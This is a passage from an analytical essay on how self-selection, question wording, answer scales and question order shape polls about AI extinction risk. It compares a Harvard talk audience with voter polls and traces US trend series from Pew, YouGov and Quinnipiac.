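A larger sample would not have helped. If 8,900 people had answered, with the same k, 93% of them would still have agreed, and the margin of error would have been half a percentage point. The narrower margin would make a misleading figure look more certain. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." For the Facebook vaccine survey, Bradley and colleagues calculated that 250,000 weekly responses were worth fewer than 10 random ones in April 2021.

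Careful recruitment improved accuracy more than sample size or weighting did. Ipsos had recruited its panel by mail from a list of home addresses, and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Ipsos wave using only the age and gender categories available to the Facebook survey, the estimate became about 1 point worse, leaving it 2 points too high. Facebook's estimate for the same period was 11 points too high. Some opt-in samples are accurate, though. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (von Glasenapp, 2025) checked 34 German surveys of vaccination among people aged 18 to 59. The opt-in web surveys varied more than any other type, but a few were among the most accurate.

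### Whether the bias cancels out over time

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who ran the Facebook survey, defend it in *Big data, big problems* by arguing that a constant bias does not distort estimates of change. They accept that the survey overestimated vaccination, but they had designed it to detect trends and local outbreaks. A pollster would have needed a random sample of nearly 4,000 people, not 10 or 20, to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as the survey did in late March 2021. Yang and colleagues also found the data more useful for estimating differences over time than for estimating levels.

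But the size of a change is harder to measure than a ranking. The Facebook survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so it overstated the rise in vaccination by more than ten points. In Germany, seven of the eight early surveys gave too low a figure for people under 60, and 23 of the 26 later ones gave too high a figure, so comparing an early survey with a late one would usually have shown too steep a rise.

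This can happen even if people's willingness to answer never changes, because a constant bias in the odds produces different errors in percentage points. With k fixed at 2.2, a survey is about 5 points too high when the true figure is 5%, and 17 points too high when it is 60%.

The same arithmetic hides change when agreement is near 100%. Suppose organisers held a similar talk every year and supporters were always 5.7 times as likely as others to take part. If agreement in the population rose enormously, from 60% to 80%, agreement in the hall would rise only from 90% to 96%. With about 90 respondents each time, chance could easily produce or conceal that difference. Surveying an audience like Harvard's is therefore a poor way to detect a trend, even if someone repeats the survey carefully.

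### The 2026 Summit on Existential Security

Selection doesn't always push answers in the expected direction. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in existential risk work, surveyed people due to attend. The results cover the 59 who agreed to make their answers public. The median respondent put the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%.

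The Harvard respondents' median was 50% before the book talk and 70% after it, higher than the summit's, although one would expect people who have built careers around these risks to be more alarmed than the audience of a book talk. The Harvard form told people to assume largely unimpeded AI development, which may have raised their answers. But the summit's question covered every cause of extinction, not only AI, which should have raised the answers there too. People who make a career in the field evidently take the risk seriously, while a talk with that title may attract people who think catastrophe is likely.

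The organisers warned that their respondents had probably already concluded that such risks deserve dedicated attention. One critic objected that the invitations favoured a single outlook, common in effective altruism offices, which he thought made up perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. He said the organisers invited people partly because they shared that outlook, gave them memos by prominent members of the group, polled them, and presented the result as a consensus of leaders.

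An organiser accepted the first point as fair for a meeting about existential risk, but thought the critic had overstated the memos' influence. Attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent, and many people had probably answered before reading them, though the organiser did not have full data on this. Another commenter disputed that the field divides so simply and listed five camps. An attendee thought about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

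The criticism applies most to the questions about priorities. The strongest agreement, shared by 43 of the 59, was that people working on existential risk should put more resources into preventing humans from seizing power with AI's help. Several of the most popular memos had emphasised that danger. Comparing people who answered before the memos circulated with those who answered later would show whether reading them affected the answers. The risk estimates look less like the product of an echo chamber, as they ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

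The Harvard problem also came up on a smaller scale in the discussion. Half of the summit's respondents gave a date between 2031 and 2036 for a 50% chance of AI that could do more than 90% of jobs. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the middle half of the answers about full automation ran from roughly 2045 to beyond 2120. One commenter thought the summit's range was narrower mostly because it asked different people, not because of the two years between the surveys. Another pointed to the difference in the questions, because it is easier to put a date on "more than 90%" than on "all".

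## How wording, answer options and setting move the result

Self-selection could account for most of the gap between the event survey and the voter poll, but how pollsters ask a question matters too. Three polls that presented the CAIS statement to Americans within seven weeks in mid-2023 give an idea of how much. In those polls, 55%, 59% and 70% agreed with the statement.

YouGov questioned 2,000 adult citizens from its opt-in panel for *Views on AI* (2023). Rethink Priorities (2023) recruited 2,407 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people small sums to take part in studies, and used a statistical model to adjust their answers to the US population. YouGov also conducted the third survey, the voter poll, for AIPI.

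| Poll | Dates in 2023 | Agreed | Disagreed | Took neither side | Agreed, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 1–5 June | 55% | 18% | 27% | 75% |
| Rethink Priorities | 2–3 June | 59% | 26% | 15% | 69% |
| Voter poll | 18–21 July | 70% | 11% | 19% | 86% |

Change over time can explain hardly any of the 15-point spread. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race. Its November poll found 43% (YouGov, 2023), so there is no sign of a lasting surge that summer. *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2023), which Deltapoll ran for the British government, included 1,126 Americans in October, and at most 56% of them agreed with the statement. If opinion really rose by 15 points between June and July, it must have fallen back almost as far by October.

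The voter poll left out nonvoters, but that can hardly explain the difference. If voters make up two-thirds of adults and 70% of them agree, agreement among nonvoters would have to be as low as 25% for the overall figure to be 55%.

A house effect doesn't explain it either, because YouGov conducted both the poll with the lowest agreement and the poll with the highest. When YouGov and Rethink Priorities asked about the sentence in the same week, their results were within 4 points of each other on agreement and 8 points apart on disagreement. One pair of polls can't show whether such a difference would last.

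The questionnaires are a more likely cause. YouGov's June respondents had already answered questions about jobs, schools and AI-generated photographs. According to AI Impacts, the voter poll included questions about hacking, accidental catastrophe and whether voters felt afraid of AI, and gave brief arguments before many of its policy questions. If some of these came before the CAIS statement, voters would have been thinking about danger when they read it. AIPI describes its core mission as showing that the public has valid concerns about AI, which may have influenced its choice of questions.

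The voter poll also shows how far wording can move a result. Given a choice between going "slowly and deliberately" and speeding up, 82% of voters chose to go slowly. When the choice was between slowing AI down and developing it more quickly, 72% chose to slow it down. A smaller majority, 62%, agreed that it would be good if progress stopped or slowed significantly, and 49% supported a legally enforced pause. These are different proposals, so a voter can consistently accept one and reject another. But a journalist could use this one poll to report support for slowing AI as low as 49% or as high as 82%.

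### The statement outside the United States

*AI Safety Paper* (Dupont, 2023) reports polling of UK adults by the research company Public First in August and September 2023. Of those who saw the CAIS statement, 48% agreed and 12% disagreed. In Deltapoll's October survey of nine countries, agreement ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea, and disagreement was no higher than 13% in any country.

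Agreement was lower than in that summer's American polls mainly because more people took neither side. Even in Germany, at least three-quarters of those who took a side agreed.

The British government's summary of the Deltapoll survey quotes the sentence without the words "from AI". If respondents saw the same wording, Deltapoll asked them about extinction from any cause, though in a survey about AI most people would probably have assumed it meant extinction from AI.

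### Agreement as a habit

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. Some people agree out of politeness, and others because it takes less effort than thinking of an objection. The CAIS statement is easy to agree with because few people have an argument ready against reducing the risk of extinction.

To measure acquiescence, a pollster can show half the sample, chosen at random, a statement with the opposite meaning. Suppose a fraction *a* of people agree with either version, and a fraction *t* of everyone else supports the original. Leaving aside people who are undecided:

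**agreement with the original = a + (1 − a)t**

**agreement with the opposite = a + (1 − a)(1 − t)**

Researchers can estimate how many people agree out of habit by asking half the respondents whether they agree that AI risk should be a global priority, and the other half whether they agree that it should not. If everyone else agrees with exactly one of the two statements, the two agreement rates add up to 100% plus the share who agree out of habit. If 70% of the first half and 40% of the second agreed, the total would be 110%, so 10% of people would be agreeing out of habit. Among the other 90%, support for making AI risk a global priority would be 67%.

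Asking people whether they agree with each of two opposite statements can show whether they tend to agree regardless of content, but only if the statements are true opposites. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October 2025, 69.5% of Americans agreed that AI will have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% agreed that it will have valuable ones. If the same people answered both questions, at least 21% agreed with both. Some of them may have agreed regardless of content, but a person can also reasonably believe both statements.

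The discrepancy is larger for trust in AI companies. In June 2023 the pollster Ipsos found that 15% of Americans trusted the groups and companies developing AI to do so responsibly, while 83% didn't. Five weeks later, in July, 48% agreed with the statement "I trust these tech companies to keep their commitment to responsibly develop AI", and 42% disagreed. In between, the White House had announced voluntary commitments by AI companies, which the July statement referred to. That news may explain part of the 33-point difference, but it would be unusual for trust to rise that much in five weeks.

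Acquiescence can't explain why the three American polls differed, because all three asked whether people agreed with the same sentence. It probably raised all three results, and the Harvard one as well. It matters more in comparisons between an agree-or-disagree question and another kind. Dupont gives an example of how much the format can matter. When Public First asked people to select all the technologies they thought likely within 30 years, 43% selected a computer program as intelligent as a human. In another poll, which asked directly whether this was likely, 72% said it was. People can leave an item in a list unselected without any effort, while the direct question makes them consider it.

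### The middle of the scale

Many people have no firm opinion about AI, and the answer options determine how a survey records them. King's College London (2026) asked 2,000 people in the UK whether they agreed with seven statements about AI, such as "AI is positive for humanity". On each statement, between 25% and 34% chose "neither agree nor disagree". Without that option, these people would have had to pick a side, answer "don't know" or skip the question.

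YouGov's June 2023 poll on the CAIS statement had no neutral option, but 27% chose "not sure". Rethink Priorities offered a neutral option, and 12% chose it. In total, the share taking neither side was 12 percentage points lower in the Rethink Priorities poll than in YouGov's. Agreement was 4 points higher and disagreement 8 points higher, as if people who would have answered "not sure" to YouGov had split two to one against the statement.

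The voter poll doesn't fit that pattern. The share of people taking neither side was 8 points lower than in YouGov's June poll, but agreement was 15 points higher. Even if all 8 points went to agreement, the other 7 match the drop in disagreement from 18% to 11%. So answer options for undecided people can explain at most about half of the difference in agreement between the two YouGov polls.

The share of people who say they are concerned can also depend on whether the scale includes a mild level of concern. In May 2023, Fox News asked registered voters whether they were "extremely", "very", "not very" or "not at all" concerned about AI, and found 56% concerned and 34% "not very" concerned. In August, Axios and Morning Consult offered "very", "somewhat", "not too" and "not at all", and found 66% concerned and 14% "not too" concerned. People who were a little worried could choose "somewhat"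 in the Axios and Morning Consult poll, but in the Fox poll they had to choose between "very" and "not very".

Kestin and Soares used a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Before the talk, 83 of the 89 attendees (93%) agreed, so different options could not have raised that figure much, though they might have lowered it by giving hesitant people another answer to choose. The options in the comparison poll matter more, because many more people in that poll took neither side.

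How a pollster treats undecided people affects the share who strongly agree less than it affects the total share who agree. Before the talk, 73% of the Harvard audience strongly agreed, compared with 25% in YouGov's June poll. The audience therefore differed from the poll even more in how strongly people agreed than in how many agreed.

### Random assignment to wordings

In a split-ballot experiment, a pollster randomly divides one sample into groups and gives each group a different version of a question. The groups come from the same population and answer the same pollster at the same time, so any difference between their answers is due to the wording or to chance.

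In April 2023, YouGov ran a wording experiment on a proposed six-month pause in some kinds of AI development. It randomly assigned 1,000 adult citizens to see the question alone, with technology leaders' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", or with both those fears and the critics' reply. Support was 57%, 61% and 60%, respectively. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, at least for the versions it tested.

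With about 333 people in each group, the standard error of a difference is nearly 4 percentage points, so the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a wording effect only if the effect was about 11 points or more. YouGov's result rules out a very large effect, but the experiment could easily have missed one of 5 points, which is about the size of change that people hope to find in opinion about AI risk.

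One of the three versions repeated a question from a YouGov poll of 20,810 adults conducted earlier that month. Support was 69% in that poll, 8 points higher than in the experiment, a gap that chance would seldom produce. YouGov notes that the first poll came shortly after the open letter proposing the pause, but the preceding questions also differed. In the experiment, respondents had first considered nine ways humanity might end. Because the timing and the preceding questions both changed, we can't tell which one lowered support.

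Rethink Priorities asked respondents both how much they agreed with the CAIS statement and how much they supported it, and varied which question came first.

| Answer format | In favour | Neutral | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree | 59% | 12% | 26% |
| Support or oppose | 58% | 18% | 22% |

The format barely changed the share of people in favour, but it shifted several percentage points between neutral and opposed. Some people apparently disagree with the sentence but don't want to oppose it. Because everyone answered in both formats, some may have adjusted their second answer to match their first. Comparing only people's first answers would make this a proper split-ballot experiment.

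Pollsters also use random assignment to limit the effect of answer order. For AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), half the sample of 1,036 adults saw the answer options in reverse order. Rethink Priorities did the same with its scales. Reversing the options splits the advantage of being listed first between the two ends of the scale, though it doesn't stop people from favouring the first answer they see.

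### Earlier questions and the lecture hall

A question can affect answers to later ones by bringing certain facts to mind or committing people to a position. In YouGov's large April 2023 poll, the question about AI ending the human race came after one about AI overtaking human intelligence and one about pausing AI development that mentioned "profound risks". Critics said these earlier questions might have frightened people. For the second poll, YouGov dropped the question about intelligence, moved the one about a pause to later, and listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction. The share of people who were concerned was again 46%.

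This is some evidence that the earlier questions had not inflated the first result. It is weaker evidence than a split-ballot experiment would give, because YouGov changed several things at once and the effects of those changes may have cancelled out. In the second poll, for example, YouGov didn't ask people about their concern if they had said extinction by AI was impossible. That could have lowered the figure, while having people consider one catastrophe after another could have raised it.

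Early in the second poll, 43% of respondents were concerned about the end of the human race from any cause. Later in the same poll, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it and 53% about a pandemic doing so. Anyone concerned about extinction from one cause should also be concerned about extinction from any cause, so the first figure should have been at least as high as the others. Naming a cause makes the danger easier to picture, and YouGov attributes the result to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event more likely than a general one that includes it.

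For the same reason, comparing a narrower question with a later, broader one can't show whether opinion changed. In March 2026, YouGov found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, compared with 46% for AI in April 2023. The 2023 poll suggests that the vaguer question would get a lower figure even if opinion stayed the same, so the difference doesn't show that fear declined.

At Harvard, attendees saw the CAIS statement after estimating the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment and then rating their confidence in that estimate. Someone who has just put that probability at "roughly a coin flip" would find it hard to deny that preventing such an outcome should be a priority. The voters may also have had to think about extinction before they saw the statement, but they probably didn't have to estimate its probability.

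The setting may have added to this. The organisers showed attendees a code and web address for the survey in the hall. Harvard's notice for the talk had included the claim that the race to build superhuman AI "has put us on the path to extinction". The speaker was also one of the two researchers, and people sometimes give the answers they think a researcher wants. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the talk may have created social pressure to report higher risk estimates afterwards, and that anonymity reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. They had also told participants that they would compare answers from before and after the talk, so everyone knew the organisers were looking for a change.

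Of the attendees, 61% didn't change their estimate of the risk, and none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. This suggests that social pressure alone didn't produce the shifts, since it might be expected to affect everybody. Newcomers might be more open to pressure than experts, but they also had more to learn from the talk.

The answers given before the talk put a rough limit on how much the setting could have mattered. Of the 83 people who agreed with the CAIS statement, 65 agreed strongly and 18 less firmly. If all 18 would have given a neutral answer alone at home, agreement would have been 73%, which would close nearly all of the gap with the voter poll. If only 10 would have, agreement would have been 82%. To measure the effect directly, organisers could ask a random half of registrants to answer at home the day before the talk.

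### A rise of 27 points or a fall of 3

When polls use different questions, the apparent trend can depend on which earlier poll is the baseline. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September 2026 that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival. That is 27 points higher than YouGov's 46% in April 2023, but 3 points lower than the voter poll's 76% in July 2023.

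| Poll | What people were concerned about | Answers counted as concern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | AI causing the end of the human race | Very 19%, somewhat 27% | 46% |
| Voter poll, July 2023 | AI as a threat to the existence of the human race | Extremely 24%, very 19%, somewhat 33% | 76% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Future AI potentially threatening human survival | Very 38%, somewhat 35% | 73% |

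AIPI reported that 76% of voters "believe" AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. But the breakdown AI Impacts gives shows degrees of concern, and the 76% is the sum of the top three. The only answer it lists below "somewhat concerned" is "not at all concerned", which 18% chose. YouGov's scale also had "not very concerned" between those two, and 24% chose it in November 2023. If all of them had answered "somewhat concerned" because "not very concerned" wasn't offered, YouGov's total that month would have risen from 43% to 67%. The missing option could therefore account for most of the gap between the two polls.

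Differences in the event described probably explain part of the remaining gap. YouGov asked how concerned people were that AI would end the human race, while the other two polls asked about a threat. A threat may never come true, and Quinnipiac softened it further with "potentially". YouGov's question is also ambiguous. Two people with the same view of the danger may answer differently, one saying "very concerned" because extinction would be terrible and the other "not very" because they think it improbable.

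Counting only the strongest answers doesn't show whether concern rose or fell. The share who were "very concerned" went from 19% in YouGov's poll to 38% in Quinnipiac's, but 43% in the voter poll were extremely or very concerned.

The trend also depends on which earlier poll is used as the starting point. In May 2023, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61% of Americans believed AI's uncontrollable effects could put humankind's future at risk. Measured from that poll, the rise to 73% would be 12 points. A Quinnipiac poll that month found that 54% thought AI posed a danger to humanity. But it asked people to choose between danger and benefit, so the 54% and the 73% aren't comparable, even though both come from Quinnipiac.

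The later figures are just as inconsistent. Two weeks before Quinnipiac released its 73% figure, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a figure 10 points lower. On the same day, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described about two-thirds of respondents, apparently in the same poll, as warning of "moderate risk". A writer could therefore use real polls to show either a steep rise, from 46% to 73%, or a decline, from 76% to 63%. YouGov has asked its own question repeatedly, and its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern has risen since 2023 among liberals but hardly changed among conservatives.

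### Agreeing that something matters and putting it first

The CAIS statement calls for AI risk to be "a global priority", and people can agree to any number of priorities. Asking them to choose among issues produces a very different result. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In that poll, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

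The headline's 25% are voters who thought AI was likely to cause extinction but didn't put it in their top two. About 2% thought extinction likely and did rank AI there. So roughly two-thirds of the 6% who put AI in their top two didn't think it was likely to cause extinction, and presumably had jobs or something else in mind. A rise in that 6% would therefore be poor evidence of growing fear of extinction.

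A voter who cares a great deal about AI may still put the cost of living and health care first when given only two choices, so a low ranking doesn't show that voters don't care. Dupont makes the same point about the UK. When Public First asked people to choose three issues on which politicians should do more, 4% picked regulating new technologies such as AI, while 50% picked hospital waiting lists. But 48% agreed with the CAIS statement in the same research project. Dupont thinks the ranking is too demanding a test of concern, and notes that other abstract issues, such as accelerating scientific progress, scored similarly low.

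Even in a list of catastrophes, AI can worry many people and still rank low. Public First (2023) polled 2,052 US adults that March and found that 56% were worried about AI over the next 50 years, which ranked it sixth of seven dangers. In YouGov's second April poll, AI ranked fifth of nine possible causes of extinction, behind nuclear weapons and pandemics, the two risks listed alongside it in the CAIS statement.

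Rankings can also change because of events that have nothing to do with AI. If a war or recession pushed AI out of people's top two issues, the 6% figure would fall even if nobody had become less worried about AI. Agreement with the CAIS statement has the opposite weakness, since people can agree without giving up any other priority.

People can consider a danger serious when a pollster raises it but worry little about it in daily life. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of US adults worried little or not at all in their daily lives about negative effects of AI, while YouGov found that 46% were concerned about extinction. Rethink Priorities' estimate was 68% in June, even though a majority agreed with the CAIS statement.

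### Why attendees said 50% and researchers 5%

Kestin and Soares adapted their probability question from the 2023 expert survey. The median answer in their survey was ten times the experts' median, but part of that gap comes from comparing medians rather than means. The means were 50.5% in their survey and 16.2% in the expert survey, a ratio of about three, because a minority of researchers gave much higher estimates than the rest and raised the expert mean.

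The list of seven ranges on the Harvard form may have influenced which number people had in mind, although sorting typed numbers into those ranges can't turn 5% into 50%. Each range came with a description, and the one for 20–40% was "possible but unlikely". Someone who thinks of extinction in those words might type 5% into an empty box but choose 20–40% from the list.

People may also assume that the middle option in a list is a normal answer. Public First's March 2023 poll gave Americans six options for the risk that AI would cause human extinction within a hundred years. The median was 1%, the third-lowest option. Three months later, Rethink Priorities let people enter any percentage for extinction by 2100, and the median was 15%. Public First asked about a longer period, which should, if anything, have made its median higher. At Harvard, the median fell in the middle option, 40–60%. This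 doesn't prove that the list produced the answer, since the audience had come to hear about extinction and moved up a range after the talk. But the difference between 1% and 15% shows that a median probability means little unless the answer options are reported with it.

The typed answers also varied widely. Rethink Priorities estimated that the most common answer was about 1%, the mean was 26%, and 13% of people would put the chance at exactly zero. A newspaper could report the 1%, the 26% or the median of 15% as what "the average American" thinks.

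The researchers also answered without the Harvard form's "unimpeded" condition, so they had to allow for governments or others stepping in. If *u* is the chance that nobody does, the two kinds of estimate are related by:

**overall risk = u × risk if unimpeded + (1 − u) × risk otherwise**

An attendee might put the risk at 50% if companies proceed unimpeded and 10% otherwise, and think each course equally likely. Their overall estimate would be 30%. To bring it down to the researchers' 5% without changing the 50% figure, they would have to be at least 90% sure that someone will intervene and believe that intervention would remove the danger entirely. The condition can explain a good part of the gap for some people, but few of those who came to hear Soares are likely to have been that confident that intervention would happen and succeed.

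An experiment could separate the effect of the ranges from the remaining difference between the audience and the researchers, which no calculation can do. At a future talk, organisers could randomly give half the audience the original question with an empty box and the other half the version with ranges. Adding the "unimpeded" condition for a random half of each group would measure its effect as well.

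### What people understood by "AI"

Even when a pollster repeats a question word for word, respondents may understand it differently if the meaning of the words has changed. In YouGov's June 2023 poll, 42% of respondents had never used AI tools and another 17% weren't sure how often they did. According to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*, Quinnipiac found in March 2026 that 27% had never used AI and more than half had used it for research. The two pollsters asked about use differently, so it is uncertain how far the share who had never used AI fell, but far more people now know AI from their own experience.

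When Public First asked Britons in 2023 to explain in their own words why human-level AI would be safe or dangerous, several mentioned the *Terminator* films. In September 2026, Quinnipiac introduced its poll results with recent warnings about rogue AI agents. In that poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous agents doing the harm. The CAIS statement covers both dangers, so someone who pictured killer robots in 2023 and someone who pictures terrorists with a chatbot in 2026 can agree with it for different reasons.

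Familiarity with AI could raise or lower concern. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about it ending the human race, compared with 37% of those who never did. Age may explain part of this difference, because younger people were also much more worried than older ones, so concern may not grow as more people take up AI. *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion surveys, finds that awareness has risen steadily, while the evidence on how sentiment is changing is mixed.

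Answers about AI risk can change because what "AI" refers to has changed. If AI systems have become more dangerous and people have noticed, their opinion has changed for a good reason, and a survey should register it. But reported concern would also rise if people had merely started to think of something else when they heard the word. Pollsters could check for this by asking a random part of each sample what they had in mind, and keeping those answers with the percentages.

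## What repeated questions show about change since 2021

The best evidence of a real change in opinion about AI comes from questions that one pollster has repeated with the same population, but few such series exist. Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics, describes comparable opinion data on the subject as rare. Its trend charts use two recurring YouGov questions, one about losing a job to automation and one about robots becoming more intelligent than people.

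Other repeated questions, more closely related to AI risk, show a jump in concern in the first half of 2023, most of it probably before the voter poll. Changes since then have been much smaller or conflicting.

### No later US poll of the CAIS statement

A new poll of the CAIS statement with a general US sample would be the best evidence of a change in how Americans prioritise AI risk, but no pollster appears to have published one in 2025 or 2026. Rethink Priorities tested the exact sentence in June 2023, and Deltapoll's survey that October seems to have been the last to ask a general US sample about it.

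AIPI, which commissioned the voter poll, asked 1,007 likely voters 35 questions on 10 and 11 June 2026 (*AI Toplines*, 2026), but didn't include the CAIS statement. The nearest substitute, which 84% agreed with, was a statement that more powerful AI brings a serious risk of losing control and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed.

Comparing that 84% with the voter poll's 70% doesn't show that agreement rose by 14 points. The 2026 statement doesn't mention extinction, pandemics, nuclear war or a global priority. It also makes two claims at once, so a voter who doubts the danger may still agree because they want Congress to monitor AI companies. The sample changed too, from voters on YouGov's panel to likely voters on unnamed "web panels".

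### Pew's question about daily life

The longest series comes from the Pew Research Center, which has asked Americans since November 2021 how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives all six results.

| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
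| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose by 14 points in less than eight months and then stopped rising. The 2026 survey of 3,488 people had a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the difference between two surveys of that size has a margin of about 2.5 points. The 14-point rise is far outside that margin, but the four results since then are all within 2 points of each other, which is no more than chance would produce if opinion had not changed.

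A writer can correctly report that concern has risen from 37% to 52% since 2021, but the whole rise had happened by the time of Pew's 2023 survey, which began ten days after YouGov finished the voter poll on 21 July. The rise therefore can't explain why the audience at the Harvard talk in 2026 agreed with the CAIS statement more often than voters did in July 2023.

Pew's 2021 question asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a sentence explaining that AI programs learn tasks humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. Pew had dropped both the phrase and the explanation by December 2022. Concern barely differed between those two surveys, so either the wording made little difference or its effect cancelled out a real change in opinion. In any case, Pew used the new wording both before and after the jump in concern.

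The other change was in how people took the surveys. Until June 2024 Pew ran them entirely online and lent tablets to people without internet access. Since then it has interviewed some people by telephone. The total moved by only 1 point between the last online-only survey and the first with telephone interviews. Those interviews might have brought in people with different views of technology, but a large effect on the total would have been hidden only if opinion had really changed by about as much in the opposite direction.

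### Opposite trends among younger and older adults

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) breaks the "more concerned" answer down by age and shows two large shifts that don't appear in the flat total.

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
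| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group between 2022 and 2023. But from 2023 to 2026, it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. All of the rise among adults under 30 came after August 2024, and between then and 2026 the share of them who were more excited than concerned fell from 19% to 11%.

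These results are less precise than the national ones. If about 450 of the 3,488 people in the 2026 survey were under 30, the margin of error for that group would be about 5 points, and the margin for a change between two surveys would be about 7. The 8-point rise in the last year is therefore only just larger than the margin, but the 16-point rise since 2024 is well above it. The decline among people aged 50 to 64 is also unlikely to be due to chance, since their figure has fallen in each of the last three surveys.

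Changes in worry about AI since the voter poll differ between groups of Americans. A survey of only students would have found a steep rise, while a survey of only people approaching retirement would have found a fall.

### YouGov's question about the end of the human race

Pew asks about daily life, which includes chatbots at work and fake videos as well as catastrophes. YouGov has repeatedly asked how concerned, if at all, people are that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth, which is much closer to the CAIS statement.

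| Date | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| March 2025 | not given | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% |

The 2023 results come from two YouGov surveys, the first of which had the unusually large sample (YouGov, 2023; YouGov, 2023). The low figure from late 2024 comes from *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*, a summary of YouGov's research on the marketing site MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) reports both 2025 figures, and the newest figure comes from a YouGov results file (YouGov, 2026).

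That last survey began 20 days after the Harvard talk, so it is very well timed for judging Kestin and Soares's suggestion. It found 45% of Americans concerned about extinction and 18% very concerned. Both shares were 1 point lower than in April 2023, three years earlier.

Between those dates, concern fell and recovered. The drop from 46% to 36% is about five standard errors after allowing for weighting, and the recovery to 45% is more than three, so chance is not a plausible explanation for either. The 6-point rise between March and June 2025 is less certain, at a little over two standard errors if the March sample was about as large as the others.

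Even within this one series, the measured change depends on the baseline. In spring 2026, concern about extinction was 9 points higher than in late 2024, 2 points higher than in November 2023, and 1 point lower than in April 2023.

YouGov kept the question and its opt-in panel the same throughout, but it describes the earlier samples as adults and the later ones as adult citizens. This change probably made little difference. If non-citizens are about a tenth of US adults, leaving them out would move the result by 2 points only if their concern differed from citizens' by about 20 points. YouGov also surveyed both kinds of sample in April 2023 and found 46% both times.

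The effect of the question's position in the survey is harder to judge. In the large April 2023 poll, it was the last of three questions. In 2026 it was number 30 in the published list, after questions about deepfakes, job losses, conscious machines and whether people trust AI with deadly force. YouGov also left 55 questions from that survey out of its file. Asking about other dangers first might make extinction seem more likely, or it might make extinction seem remote compared with deepfakes, which 63% were very concerned about.

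The share of people who were "not sure" fell from 13% in April 2023 to 11% that November, then rose to 18% in spring 2026. Among people who gave an opinion, the share who were concerned barely changed, from 53% in April 2023 to 54% in 2026, so the increase in "not sure" answers doesn't hide a rise in concern.

In a YouGov survey that ended on 1 March 2026, 41% were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race. This result doesn't belong in the series because the question didn't name AI. Using it as the next reading after June 2025 would show a small decline in concern, whereas the question that named AI, asked a month after this survey, showed a small rise.

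### Political differences and the months after the talk

YouGov has asked its extinction question again since the talk. In September 2026, it reported that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives who were concerned had gone from 45% to 44%. If liberals are about a quarter of adults, their change alone would add nearly 5 points to the national figure.

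Much of this rise may be recent. In the survey of March and April 2026, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were concerned, a gap that chance could easily produce. In September, liberals and conservatives were 17 points apart, which suggests that opinion divided further over the summer, although party and ideology aren't the same and many Democrats don't call themselves liberal. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in a survey later that month, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

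If concern did rise that summer, it was too late to affect the people who went to hear Soares in March. Even if someone looking at the polls in December 2026 correctly sees growing public alarm, they may be wrong to read the same trend into the Harvard result.

### Shorter series on harm, worry and expected impact

Several other pollsters found that Americans became more negative about AI between 2025 and 2026. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asks whether AI will do more good than harm in people's day-to-day lives, or more harm than good. The share expecting more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Quinnipiac's interviewers call randomly generated phone numbers, and the March 2026 poll of 1,397 adults had a margin of error of 3.3 points, so the 11-point rise is well beyond chance.

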